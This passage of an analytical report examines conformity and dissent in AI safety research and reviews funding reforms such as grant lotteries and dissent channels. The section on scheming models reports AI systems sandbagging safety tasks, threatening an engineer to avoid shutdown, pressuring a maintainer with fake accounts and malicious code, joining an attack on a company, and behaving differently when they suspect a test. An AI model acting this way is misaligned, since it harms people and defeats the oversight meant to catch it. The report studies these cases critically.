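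A person who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 described an even stronger pressure at the company, where concern about advanced AI was then the dissenting view. When someone asked a researcher about the risk of human extinction from AI, the recommended answer was that such alarmism came from science fiction. It took months of internal argument to change this, and the resistance came from middle layers of the organisation rather than the top.

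Some quantitative evidence also suggests that the line between safety and capabilities had blurred. *Safetywashing*, a study of the tests used in AI safety, found that scores on about half of the tests it examined closely tracked general capability, according to a comment by one of its researchers in the same discussion. A company could therefore improve its scores on those tests just by building a more powerful model. This supports Ngo's claim that "alignment research" had become a loose label, but it doesn't show whether the cause was wishful thinking, fear or honest confusion.

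### Replies to Ngo

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, replied to an earlier post in the series that people are bad at strategy and philosophy. His example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for years planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. MIRI was independent of the AI companies, so if its plan was as unwise as Dai thinks, courage and independence don't guarantee good judgement. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed harmlessly, because it began with theory instead of expensive experiments.

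Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise advanced AI, defended the work on human feedback. Marks argued that researchers should try a simple method before a complicated one, because otherwise they can't tell which part is helping. If someone trained a model with debate and it behaved well, the reason might be the human ratings rather than the debate. Marks also thought that AI could have developed in worse ways. For example, today's models often write out their reasoning in language that people can read, which other designs might not have done.

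Settling the argument would require knowing what would have happened if alignment researchers had stayed away from AI companies. ChatGPT might have arrived a little later from people who cared less about safety, or the delay might have given researchers several more useful years. Ngo argues that people who keep achieving the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with power, but he does not claim to know whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world. Without an estimate of the harm, it is hard to show that these people reasoned badly. In the terms of the promotion model, the field's tests have low power here, so believers in either strategy can stay in the field for decades without meeting strong evidence against it.

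In one comment, Ngo writes that the alignment community "has ossified", much as mainstream machine learning did in the 2010s and the AI companies have in the 2020s. In those other groups, he says, people may concede each point about the dangers of advanced AI, then say they can't do much to help and go back to what they were doing. If alignment researchers respond this way to sound criticism of their own strategy, their field is ossified as defined earlier. The commenter he was answering rejected the comparison, arguing that the good work clearly outweighed the harm. Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone who rejects such criticism has weighed it or is unable to take it in.

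Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, explained why the behaviour Ngo wants is rare. In early 2023 his group noticed that language models would do better if they had space to work through a problem, as a person does on paper. The group kept quiet because publishing the idea might speed up AI development. It got almost no credit for this, and struggled to keep staff and raise money until its funding improved in 2026. A group that had published such ideas would probably have grown. Kulveit also pointed out that hardly anyone hears about people who refuse to join OpenAI, while Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for leaving it on principle.

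How much an opinion harms someone's standing also depends on where in the field they work. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone wrote that in his circle, having worked for an AI company damages a person's reputation. Another commenter avoids close friendships with anyone who works at one. Others described a larger, more professional part of the field in which company researchers are the experts and have the money. AI safety may therefore have at least two orthodoxies, like the competing schools that Arnold Cooper saw in psychoanalysis, and a newcomer who conforms to one could offend people who hold the other.

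Some participants did concede points. Ngo withdrew a criticism of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, after a reader produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed publishing an important paper by Amodei's team for about six months. Marks accepted that alignment work had often made AI more commercially valuable, and advised people who want to improve the world that speeding up their favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to do so. For an Anthropic employee to write this in public is notable, although Marks is a team leader and a junior colleague might have felt less free.

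### Assumptions about what AI is and which harms count

Eric Drexler, who has long argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services rather than a single agent, criticises an assumption that Ngo and his opponents largely share. He thinks AI safety has adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma", by which he means the belief that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal with its own viewpoint and goals. Animals are like that because each one had to keep its body alive to reproduce. AI systems have no such history, so people could organise them differently, and perhaps more safely. Even the "rational agent" that many AI theorists borrow from economics began as an idealised human.

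One answer is that AI systems may pick up human tendencies, such as seeking power, from human writing. Jamie Bernardi suggests this in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted in 2023 and early 2024. AI companies have also chosen to build agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so researchers were right to prepare for them. But Drexler complains that researchers mistook a possibility for an inevitability, and the companies' choice doesn't refute that. If researchers had put more effort into safer alternatives, the companies might have had other options. Counting the grants that have supported such alternatives would show how far the field neglected them.

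In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to the field's boundaries. Although many people in the field would agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, they often reserve the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and treat bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge work on all these harms on its merits.

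A narrow focus can be a reasonable division of labour, but a field's boundary also affects what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments invite as experts. A researcher on catastrophic risks may never come across a method that researchers on bias already know for detecting hidden behaviour in a model.

### Talking apes and scheming models

AI safety researchers have particular reason to be careful about anthropomorphism when they study *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

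Ape language researchers reported that a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", which might have been an invented name or just a remark about some water and a bird. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace re-examined recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs copied what a teacher had just signed, and that his longer strings mostly repeated the same few words. The hopeful interpretation of the apes' signing had depended on anecdotes and on people who badly wanted the animals to talk.

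*Lessons from a Chimp* argues that studies of scheming often have similar faults, including a lack of clear hypotheses and control conditions. Suppose a model threatens an engineer in 20 per cent of trials after reading that the engineer will shut it down. To tell whether this is self-preservation, researchers also need trials in which nobody plans to shut the model down. It might make threats just as often in those, perhaps because the scenario reads like a thriller. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield's team also worries that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. The team doesn't say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and it acknowledges that some of the research is good.

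Evidence from 2026 answers part of this criticism. In July that year, during a test at Summerfield's own institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how the institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The early ape studies lacked this kind of comparison. The result counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, though the model may not have believed what it was told.

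In another controlled comparison, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as capabilities work. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety description and 16 per cent under the capabilities one, without admitting that its work was worse. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. This is covert behaviour by any ordinary standard, but it differs from a secret plan to gain power. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thought that an open refusal would have been right for many of them.

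The break-in at Hugging Face matters for a different reason. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on a real company, so the harm is clear however anyone interprets their behaviour. Their motives are still open to interpretation. METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, but anyone who infers a motive from what a model writes can make the ape researchers' mistake. The same caution applies to Apollo Research's October 2026 report that a model called GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its behaviour in training will shape future models. Like Washoe's swan, such passages are ambiguous evidence until someone shows that the reasoning changes what the model does.

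Scheming research also has a problem that the ape researchers did not face, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test can pass even a carefully controlled experiment. In a test that the UK institute described in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Better methods could therefore show that researchers have underestimated scheming as well as overestimated it. Claims about ape language became weaker as controls improved, but some claims about misbehaving AI have survived better controls.

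### The case for more professionalisation

The lack of control groups suggests the field may have too few professional habits rather than too many. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight of the 17 experts called AI safety too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders. Two wanted more contact with universities, because work that appears only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum usually gets less review. The interviewer chose people partly to get a variety of opinions and interviewed no one from MIRI, so these numbers don't show how common each view is in the field.

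Most professions become insular by controlling who may enter, but Transformer describes a field that became insular by leaving institutions that would have exposed it to strangers. Researchers outside universities told David Krueger that they did not write machine-learning papers because everyone they wanted to talk to was already a colleague, they did not know how, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to. The excuse about not knowing how is the easiest to fix, since a supervisor or editor can teach someone to write a paper. A programme that taught this would add to the field's professional training and make the field less insular.

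Many researchers also find journals and conferences too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "is like three years in the rest of the world". By the time a paper appears, companies may have replaced the model it describes. Peer review in computer science is also not always worth waiting for, because some overworked reviewers now leave the job to chatbots. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has publicly condemned the practice.

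Peer review could help the field catch faults such as a missing control condition. According to the evidence discussed earlier, reviewers are better at catching unacceptable work than at ranking good work. They would be less useful for judging a new theory of how AI might behave, and if they all came from mainstream machine learning, they might mark it down for being unfamiliar. A quick review by two outsiders, published alongside the paper, would provide most of the benefit without the delay.

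*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy, a code of eight principles with a scoring system for journals, funders and laboratories. Navaie distinguishes showing that a system can do something from showing that it will never do something terrible. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1 per cent could include a catastrophe. Navaie therefore argues that researchers should treat every claim that a system is safe as if it were false, and try hard to disprove it. The code aims only to make the evidence easier for outsiders to check, not to certify that any system is safe.

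To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers:

| | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Discussed remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Met the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Reported their methods and results completely | 1 |
| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0 |

With so few papers, the zero in the last row is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per cent. Navaie also scored the papers alone, using standards he helped to design, and plans a larger study with a second scorer. A more basic problem is that other teams usually replicate a finding after its publication, so a new paper can seldom cite a replication of its own findings. It could cite an outside audit, but a fairer measure would look for replications two or three years later. Mainstream machine-learning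 papers might also score zero, and the gap would then not be specific to AI safety.

Navaie's code calls for stronger evidence before anyone accepts that a system is safe, while *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield's team, calls for stronger evidence before anyone concludes that a system is scheming. A field that adopted only one of these proposals would demand more evidence for good news about AI than for bad, or the reverse. As with the hunting ban, a stricter standard for the riskier claim can be reasonable, but reviewers should say that they are applying one.

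A code could also become an orthodoxy. If funders required a high score, researchers might choose projects because they score well, much as Merton's bureaucrats came to treat following rules as an end in itself. This is less likely if the rules concern methods, such as running a control condition, than if they are based on a particular view of the danger.

### What researchers have changed their minds about

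The clearest change in AI safety is in its research methods. Much of the early work was theoretical and concerned perfectly rational agents, whereas most technical work now involves experiments on language models. Nine of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. Alex Turner said that a well-known claim in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about how AI systems learn from rewards was "entirely mistaken". Evan Hubinger defended the theoretical approach as the best available when there were no capable general models to test, but agreed that experiments had since become more useful.

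Hubinger's explanation fits the timing, since the shift came as the models improved. If he is right, the field was responding well to new evidence. But critics see the shift as a surrender. *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes his view that the field gave up clear thinking about advanced AI to conform to mainstream machine learning. Wentworth would add that experiments produce the kind of quick, visible results that keep Bob employed. These explanations can all be partly true. The theorists still hold conferences and find some funding, which at least keeps a rival approach alive.

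Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language researchers complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods because they ignored mainstream work. In 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability research, according to Transformer. At least one large employer was therefore willing to reduce its support for a popular approach, but it may have done so because the research didn't help its products, rather than because evidence changed anyone's mind.

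In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged a basic assumption about neural networks. These networks consist of many simple units called neurons. The standard view was that a single neuron usually mixes unrelated concepts, so researchers built elaborate tools to separate the concepts. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and several colleagues had described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. In the 2026 paper Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are understandable. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job when their positive and negative signals are considered separately. For instance, a neuron that gives a positive signal for French text and a negative one for legal terms seems to mix concepts only if the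 two signals are considered together.

The next month, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower, because the neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times. But Anthropic had done much to develop the older view, and Cammarata had helped introduce it, so both were publishing evidence against an assumption they had a stake in.

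This is good evidence that AI safety can revise a technical belief, but weaker evidence that it can revise a strategic one. Anyone with an open model can check what its neurons do, and few people would lose a job or a donor if the answer turned out to be simpler than expected. There is no similar way to check whether safety researchers should work for AI companies, and hundreds of people's salaries depend on the answer.

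In July 2026, employees of those companies provided some evidence on the strategic question. More than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could slow down work that their employers were racing to do, and few would have signed if they had expected to lose their jobs for it.

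Signing with a thousand others is safer than speaking alone, though, since a company can hardly fire so many skilled people at once. The letter also asked governments to act, without requiring signatories to accuse their employers of wrongdoing. By September, Amodei had called for a slowdown himself, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him, as Axios later reported. The signatories may have persuaded their leaders, or they may have known that their leaders already partly agreed. A harder test would be a letter asking one company to cancel a particular model that its leaders wanted to release.

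## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Many of the pressures described so far come from rules that funders and employers can change, such as the length of a grant or the way a panel combines its scores. Several have changed them, but few arranged a comparison in advance, so it is hard to tell whether the changes helped.

### Longer grants with room to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American research charity, weakens the incentive to stick to familiar topics by funding people instead of projects. It appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction and usually renews them. Those it does not renew get two more years of funding while they look for support elsewhere.

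*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who depended mainly on NIH grants, giving the most weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI group. Its preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks, since better selection alone should have made flops rarer. However, the selectors may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to take bigger risks anyway.

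The two groups already differed before the HHMI appointments. The blog Nintil points out that the HHMI scientists had, on average, about 2.3 times as many top papers as the comparison group by then, and 2.65 times as many over their whole careers. The career ratio understates any change because it includes the earlier papers, but the statistical adjustment still had to remove a large initial gap. Nintil also notes that the study describes NIH grants as typically lasting three years, when fewer than a tenth of the main type are that short.

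HHMI scientists also had more money, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that these scientists did not publish more papers per dollar. A funder with a fixed budget would have to support fewer people this way, which could leave a small field with less variety. The HHMI group also pulled ahead only four or five years after appointment.

The two years of funding after a failure may be the easiest part to copy, because it affects a researcher's choice of project straight away. In the earlier example of a junior researcher choosing a topic, the familiar topic was the better choice whenever the next contract was worth more than about 16 units. If failure meant losing only half of that contract's value, the threshold would rise to about 31 units.

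### Lotteries among fundable proposals

A lottery limits reviewers' power to favour ideas like their own. Reviewers first remove the proposals they consider unfit, and the funder then draws lots among some or all of the rest. One argument for this is that chance already plays a large role in funding decisions. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis that simulated different choices of reviewer for 2,705 applications and found that only 9 per cent of them won a grant every time.

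New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which fund untested ideas that could transform a field. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Three reviewers read a short anonymous proposal and vote on whether it is potentially transformative and workable. A proposal with two votes in favour enters the draw. Reviewers still made most of the decisions up to 2019, turning down 308 of 394 applications before the draw funded 56 of the remaining 86.

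If reviewers share an orthodoxy, letting them screen proposals before a grant lottery can put unconventional work at a disadvantage. Suppose 20 conventional and 10 unconventional proposals compete for 10 grants. If all 30 enter the draw, the unconventional ones win 3.3 grants on average. If reviewers let through all the conventional proposals but only two unconventional ones, that average falls to 0.9.

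A funder that draws lots among all proposals above a threshold may support one while rejecting another that is clearly better, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes. The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids most of this problem by drawing lots only when reviewers can't separate proposals close to the funding line. But an unusual idea then has to score almost high enough to be funded without the draw.

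The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for grants of up to £10,000 in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70 per cent. Asian and British Asian researchers went from 13 to 19 per cent of applicants and from 11 to 17 per cent of winners. Since both shares rose by six points, the main effect seems to have been that more of them applied. Similarly, outsiders stayed away from a subfield until its star died. A reform can work by changing who thinks it worth applying, an effect that a study of reviewers' scores would not detect.

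The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the research turned out. About 60 per cent of applicants have been passing its quality check. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, so if that pass rate held, about a third of those who entered the draw won.

A jury at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany screened out weak proposals, then chose some of the remaining projects, while a lottery chose others. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), the two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers. There was no sign that the jury's choices were much better than chance, but the foundation made only 183 grants under the whole scheme, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

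The newest evaluation concerns Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, which asks for risky ideas and gives anonymous applicants €50,000–175,000 for up to two years. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that applicants' past citations mattered less to winning, and signs of novelty mattered more, than in the Austrian Science Fund's ordinary grants. Citations to the resulting work also varied more widely, and about a quarter of grant holders said their projects had failed to meet their original aims. A funder of risky research should want these results, but the anonymity or the request for risky ideas could have produced them without a lottery.

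Funding lotteries make proper experiments possible because chance decides who gets the money. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 New Zealand researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers, but the plausible range ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a substantial benefit from none. It also tested whether a grant helps the winner, not whether a lottery finds better ideas than a panel does.

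Grant lotteries do not always save time. Three-quarters of the New Zealand applicants Liu and colleagues surveyed spent as long as usual on their proposals, presumably because they still had to persuade the reviewers.

### Letting one supporter decide

A panel that averages its scores may reject a proposal that one member loves and the others dislike. Since 2017 the Villum Foundation in Denmark has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee a grant to a single proposal. Supporters call this a "golden ticket", and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of it for 2027.

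Feliciani (2026) explains in *Wildcard in the review panel* that reviewers who choose before hearing the others may waste their wildcard on a proposal that would have won anyway, while those who choose afterwards may no longer dare to use it. So few proposals win through wildcards that a funder would need many years to collect enough of them for a statistical evaluation.

Wang looked for indirect evidence in 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference between 2017 and 2024. Suppose three reviewers give one paper scores of 9, 4 and 4, and another 6, 6 and 5. Both papers have the same average, but only the first has a champion. If champions see something that the average score doesn't reflect, papers like the first should later be cited more.

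In 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, those that at least one reviewer had rated good enough to accept ranked only 0.17 percentile points higher for citations, which is effectively no difference. Wang also asked what would have happened if the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers. Choosing those with unusually strong support from one reviewer did about as well as a lottery, while choosing the runners-up by average score did 7.75 points better than relying on one reviewer's support.

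This is a useful warning against assuming that a lone enthusiast is right. But the reviewers were only giving scores, and might choose more carefully if they had a single golden ticket to use. Wang also measured average citations, whereas golden tickets are meant to find rare successes. Citations may undervalue work that challenges a mistake the field shares, which is also a problem for Li's study of the NIH.

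### Several evaluators with their own say

In AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) applies a similar idea to a whole funding round. Its evaluators estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation, and revise their estimates as they talk. The donor specifies how far to defer to each evaluator, and software calculates the grants. If three evaluators rate one project 10, 0 and 0 and another 5, 5 and 5, a fund that averages their ratings will prefer the second. A fund that lets each evaluator direct some of the money can support both, which helps preserve the transient diversity described earlier.

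The evaluators do make different choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants, with the amount each of three groups of evaluators recommended. Only nine had support from all three groups, and 33 from just one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1,561,000 from one group, $46,000 from another and nothing from the third. A zero needn't mean disapproval, since an evaluator may see little value in adding to what others are already giving. Even so, many of these organisations would probably have received less from a committee that had to agree.

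The 2026 round went less smoothly. Applications closed on 22 April, but SFF did not publish its recommendations until 30 September. According to Manifund, the chief executive of the company that runs the process wrote that it had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company had also declined to pass on some grants that evaluators recommended. It says it will not recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or work with people who spread messages advocating violence.

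The company consulted a panel of nine outside organisations on disputed cases. The company's early messages wrongly implied that these organisations could veto grants. In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, the critic of alignment research discussed earlier, citing public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

Donors are entitled to set limits, and some of these are easy to defend. But a rule against inflaming debate is vague enough to cover harsh criticism as well as reckless rhetoric. Applicants who can't tell what the rule forbids may play it safe, as some of Good Ventures' grantees did. Funders could help by publishing such rules before a funding round opens and letting evaluators see each case in which they are applied.

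SFF's "speculation grants" involve less delay because about 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000, can approve them quickly between rounds. Lightcone Commons, the newer fund, also gives some people money to grant on their own authority. But two of its 15 evaluators, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, were among SFF's evaluators in 2025, and the two funds share their main donors. The second fund is therefore less of an alternative for an applicant whom those people have rejected at the first.

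### Foundations that plan to close

A foundation meant to last for ever gives its staff a reason to protect it, as Michels complained of political parties. Some donors therefore set an end date. The American industrialist John M. Olin told his foundation to spend everything within a generation of his death, because he feared that later trustees would abandon his conservative aims. It closed in 2005.

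Olin's reason shows the limits of this safeguard. Closing a foundation prevents drift, but it can also prevent learning, since the founder's friends spend the money before anyone with different ideas takes over. The effect on a field's orthodoxy depends on who funds the field afterwards. In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported AI safety, announced that it would close and spend its last $2.8 million or so mainly through Lightcone Commons. That moved the spending decisions from one group of insiders to another, which partly overlaps with SFF's.

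If a problem is urgent, the arithmetic favours a funder spending its endowment and closing. At a 5 per cent return, $1 billion can provide $50 million a year for ever, or about $130 million a year for ten years. But when the funder closes, all its grantees lose that money at once. Nobody seems to have compared fields whose funders closed with similar fields whose funders carried on, so the case for closing rests on argument rather than comparative evidence.

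### Real and assigned dissent

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. This should make dissent less risky, since nobody can accuse the advocate of disloyalty. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing an assigned one, and tried three versions of the assigned role. In one version, the group knew that the advocate really held the minority view. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the others.

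A possible reason comes from a related experiment by Nemeth's team, in which people who heard a devil's advocate put more effort into thinking of support for what they already believed. Hearing someone argue the other side may have made them feel that they had already considered it.

Assigned critics can still be better than none. In the 1980s David Schweiger's team found that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though members of the consensus groups were happier. These were short exercises in which nobody risked a job or a friendship. In a real organisation, a manager may appoint a devil's advocate because the sincere dissenters are too frightened to speak. It is probably better to find out who already disagrees and protect them, for example by inviting an outside critic whose income doesn't depend on the group.

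### Making opponents agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what each theory predicts. This strengthens a field's tests, because neither side can easily dismiss the design after seeing the results.

Consciousness researchers published a large example in *Nature* in 2025, testing two theories of consciousness. In global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely connected the activity is, mainly towards the back of the brain. Leading supporters of both theories helped set the predictions, and other researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures.

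Each theory passed some tests and failed an important one. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, but the researchers generally did not find one. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture, but they did not.

Neither side gave up its theory. Workspace supporters could answer that people may not have consciously registered the picture's disappearance, and their rivals could answer that the electrodes covered too little of the relevant areas. The clearest concession came from the neuroscientist Christof Koch. In 1998, before he came to support integrated information theory, he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. When the team presented its first results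 in 2023, Koch admitted he had lost and gave Chalmers a case of wine.

The collaboration did not end attempts to exclude a rival theory either. A few months later, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The experiment was still valuable to the field because anyone can now see which predictions failed and judge the excuses. But it took about seven years to get from the first planning meeting to publication.

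People who disagree about AI have tried a quicker version. In a Forecasting Research Institute project published in 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The discussion barely narrowed the gap, with the worried group's median estimate falling from 25 to 20 per cent and the sceptics' rising from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Few of the events that divided them would happen soon enough to settle the argument, which is the problem of low power again. The method should work better on questions that can be answered quickly, such as whether a model still sabotages its work in a scenario where it gains nothing by doing so.

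### Paying for criticism

A prize can reward criticism that the critics' colleagues otherwise would not. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their own movement. It drew 341 entries and paid out about $120,000. Two of the top prizes went to a detailed critique of the cost-effectiveness model used by GiveWell, which recommends charities, and a review of an influential method for forecasting advanced AI.

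Both were technical criticisms that accepted most of the movement's aims. The judges may have preferred them because they were better, or because the judges' own views made such work easier to appreciate. At least one entry criticised the movement's financial dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. FTX collapsed less than three months later, and there is no sign that anyone had reduced that dependence in response to the criticism. The contest made the criticism easier to publish but did not give anyone the job of acting on it.

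In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, awarded $225,000 to six essays on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller than many in the field believe. The judges said they did not endorse every argument, and had liked some essays for stating a conclusion clearly even when they disagreed with it. This is a generous way to treat critics, but the announcement did not link any essay to a change in the organisation's grants, so outsiders can't tell whether the contest affected its decisions.

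FTX's charitable fund had planned a stricter test before it collapsed. It published an estimate of a 15 per cent chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe if such AI was built by 2070, and offered $500,000 to anyone who persuaded it to move that estimate below 7 or above 35 per cent. The judges would still have been judging whether they had changed their own minds, but an observer could have checked whether the published estimate moved.

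The best example of criticism changing a decision comes from GiveWell. In 2022 it gave $20,000 to researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, who had argued that GiveWell was overestimating how long the benefits of treating children for parasitic worms would last. GiveWell concluded that its estimate of the programme's value should fall by 10–30 per cent, and that it would have given $2–8 million less to deworming had it known earlier. The critics had found an error in a published calculation that directly affected grants, and critics have much less to examine when a funder never writes down its reasons for a grant.

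### Formal channels for dissent

A formal channel lets employees object without going through the manager they disagree with. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send a message to senior officials, who must reply, and the rules forbid retaliation.

In July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The rules allow 30 to 60 working days for a full reply, but the Taliban took the city about a month later. Officials read the message quickly, but a channel designed for slow disputes may be little use in a fast one. Such cases also can't show how often dissent messages change policy. Formal protection for dissenters has limits too. In 2017, after about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent message against President Trump's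 travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave.

Similarly, a California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers. This could help someone who finds that a company is hiding a dangerous test result, but it would do less for someone who thinks the whole research strategy is mistaken, because there is no violation to report.

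### Why reforms stall

Many of these ideas are decades old, yet most funders still rely on ordinary peer review. Rolfes (2026) argues in *The Paradox of Reform Resistance* that one reason is how institutions choose their leaders. The people with the power to change the rules did well under them, and they tend to see their success as evidence that the rules are fair. They can believe this in good faith, because people tend to trust a test they have passed.

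The New Zealand survey hints at the same tendency. Of the applicants who had won funding through the lottery, 78 per cent thought it an acceptable method, compared with 44 per cent of those whom reviewers had rejected before the draw. The groups contained only 23 and 48 people, and unsuccessful applicants were less likely to reply. If winning does make people more likely to approve of a lottery, decades of success in peer review probably make them more likely to approve of peer review.

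Rolfes's main example is open access, the campaign to make research papers free to read. In the early 2000s its supporters challenged commercial publishers, one of which later reported a profit margin of 36 per cent. The publishers adopted the idea and charged authors instead of readers, often €1,500 or more per paper. Readers benefited, but poorer researchers now faced a barrier to publishing, and the same companies kept control. Rolfes describes this as publishers absorbing a reform rather than resisting it.

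Something similar may be happening to lotteries. Explorer Grants made up 2 per cent of the New Zealand council's spending, and the British Academy's and Austria's schemes also involve small sums. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) says its evaluation found that the programme works best as a separate scheme. A funder can point to such a scheme as proof of openness while distributing the rest of its money as before. But there is also an innocent explanation for the small sums, since careful people test a new method on small grants first, and only 40 per cent of the New Zealand applicants wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant.

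Some reforms do spread, including the "registered report", in which a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish it whatever the outcome. Reviewers therefore cannot reject a study because they dislike its results. In 2021 Anne Scheel's team found that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. Researchers may have chosen riskier hypotheses for registered reports, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Rolfes thinks the format succeeded because it fitted psychologists' existing standards and threatened nobody's position.

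To weaken insiders' control, Rolfes recommends rotating reviewers, limiting editors' terms and giving a say to people who did not follow the usual career path. Some Californian unions recovered with the help of outside activists, which is encouraging. But these remedies have had little testing, and a field with a few dozen experienced grantmakers could soon run out of people to rotate.

AI safety faces a different obstacle, which is that its safeguards last only as long as its few large donors stay interested in them. These donors can adopt a reform within weeks, without persuading a generation of professors, but they can abandon it just as quickly.

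### Choosing safeguards for a small, urgent field

The evidence for these measures varies a good deal in strength:

| Strongest evidence | Safeguards | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Sincere instead of assigned dissent | Nobody in the laboratory had much to lose by speaking |
| Comparison | Longer grants, lotteries, golden tickets, registered reports | The groups differed in other ways, or researchers only simulated the rule |
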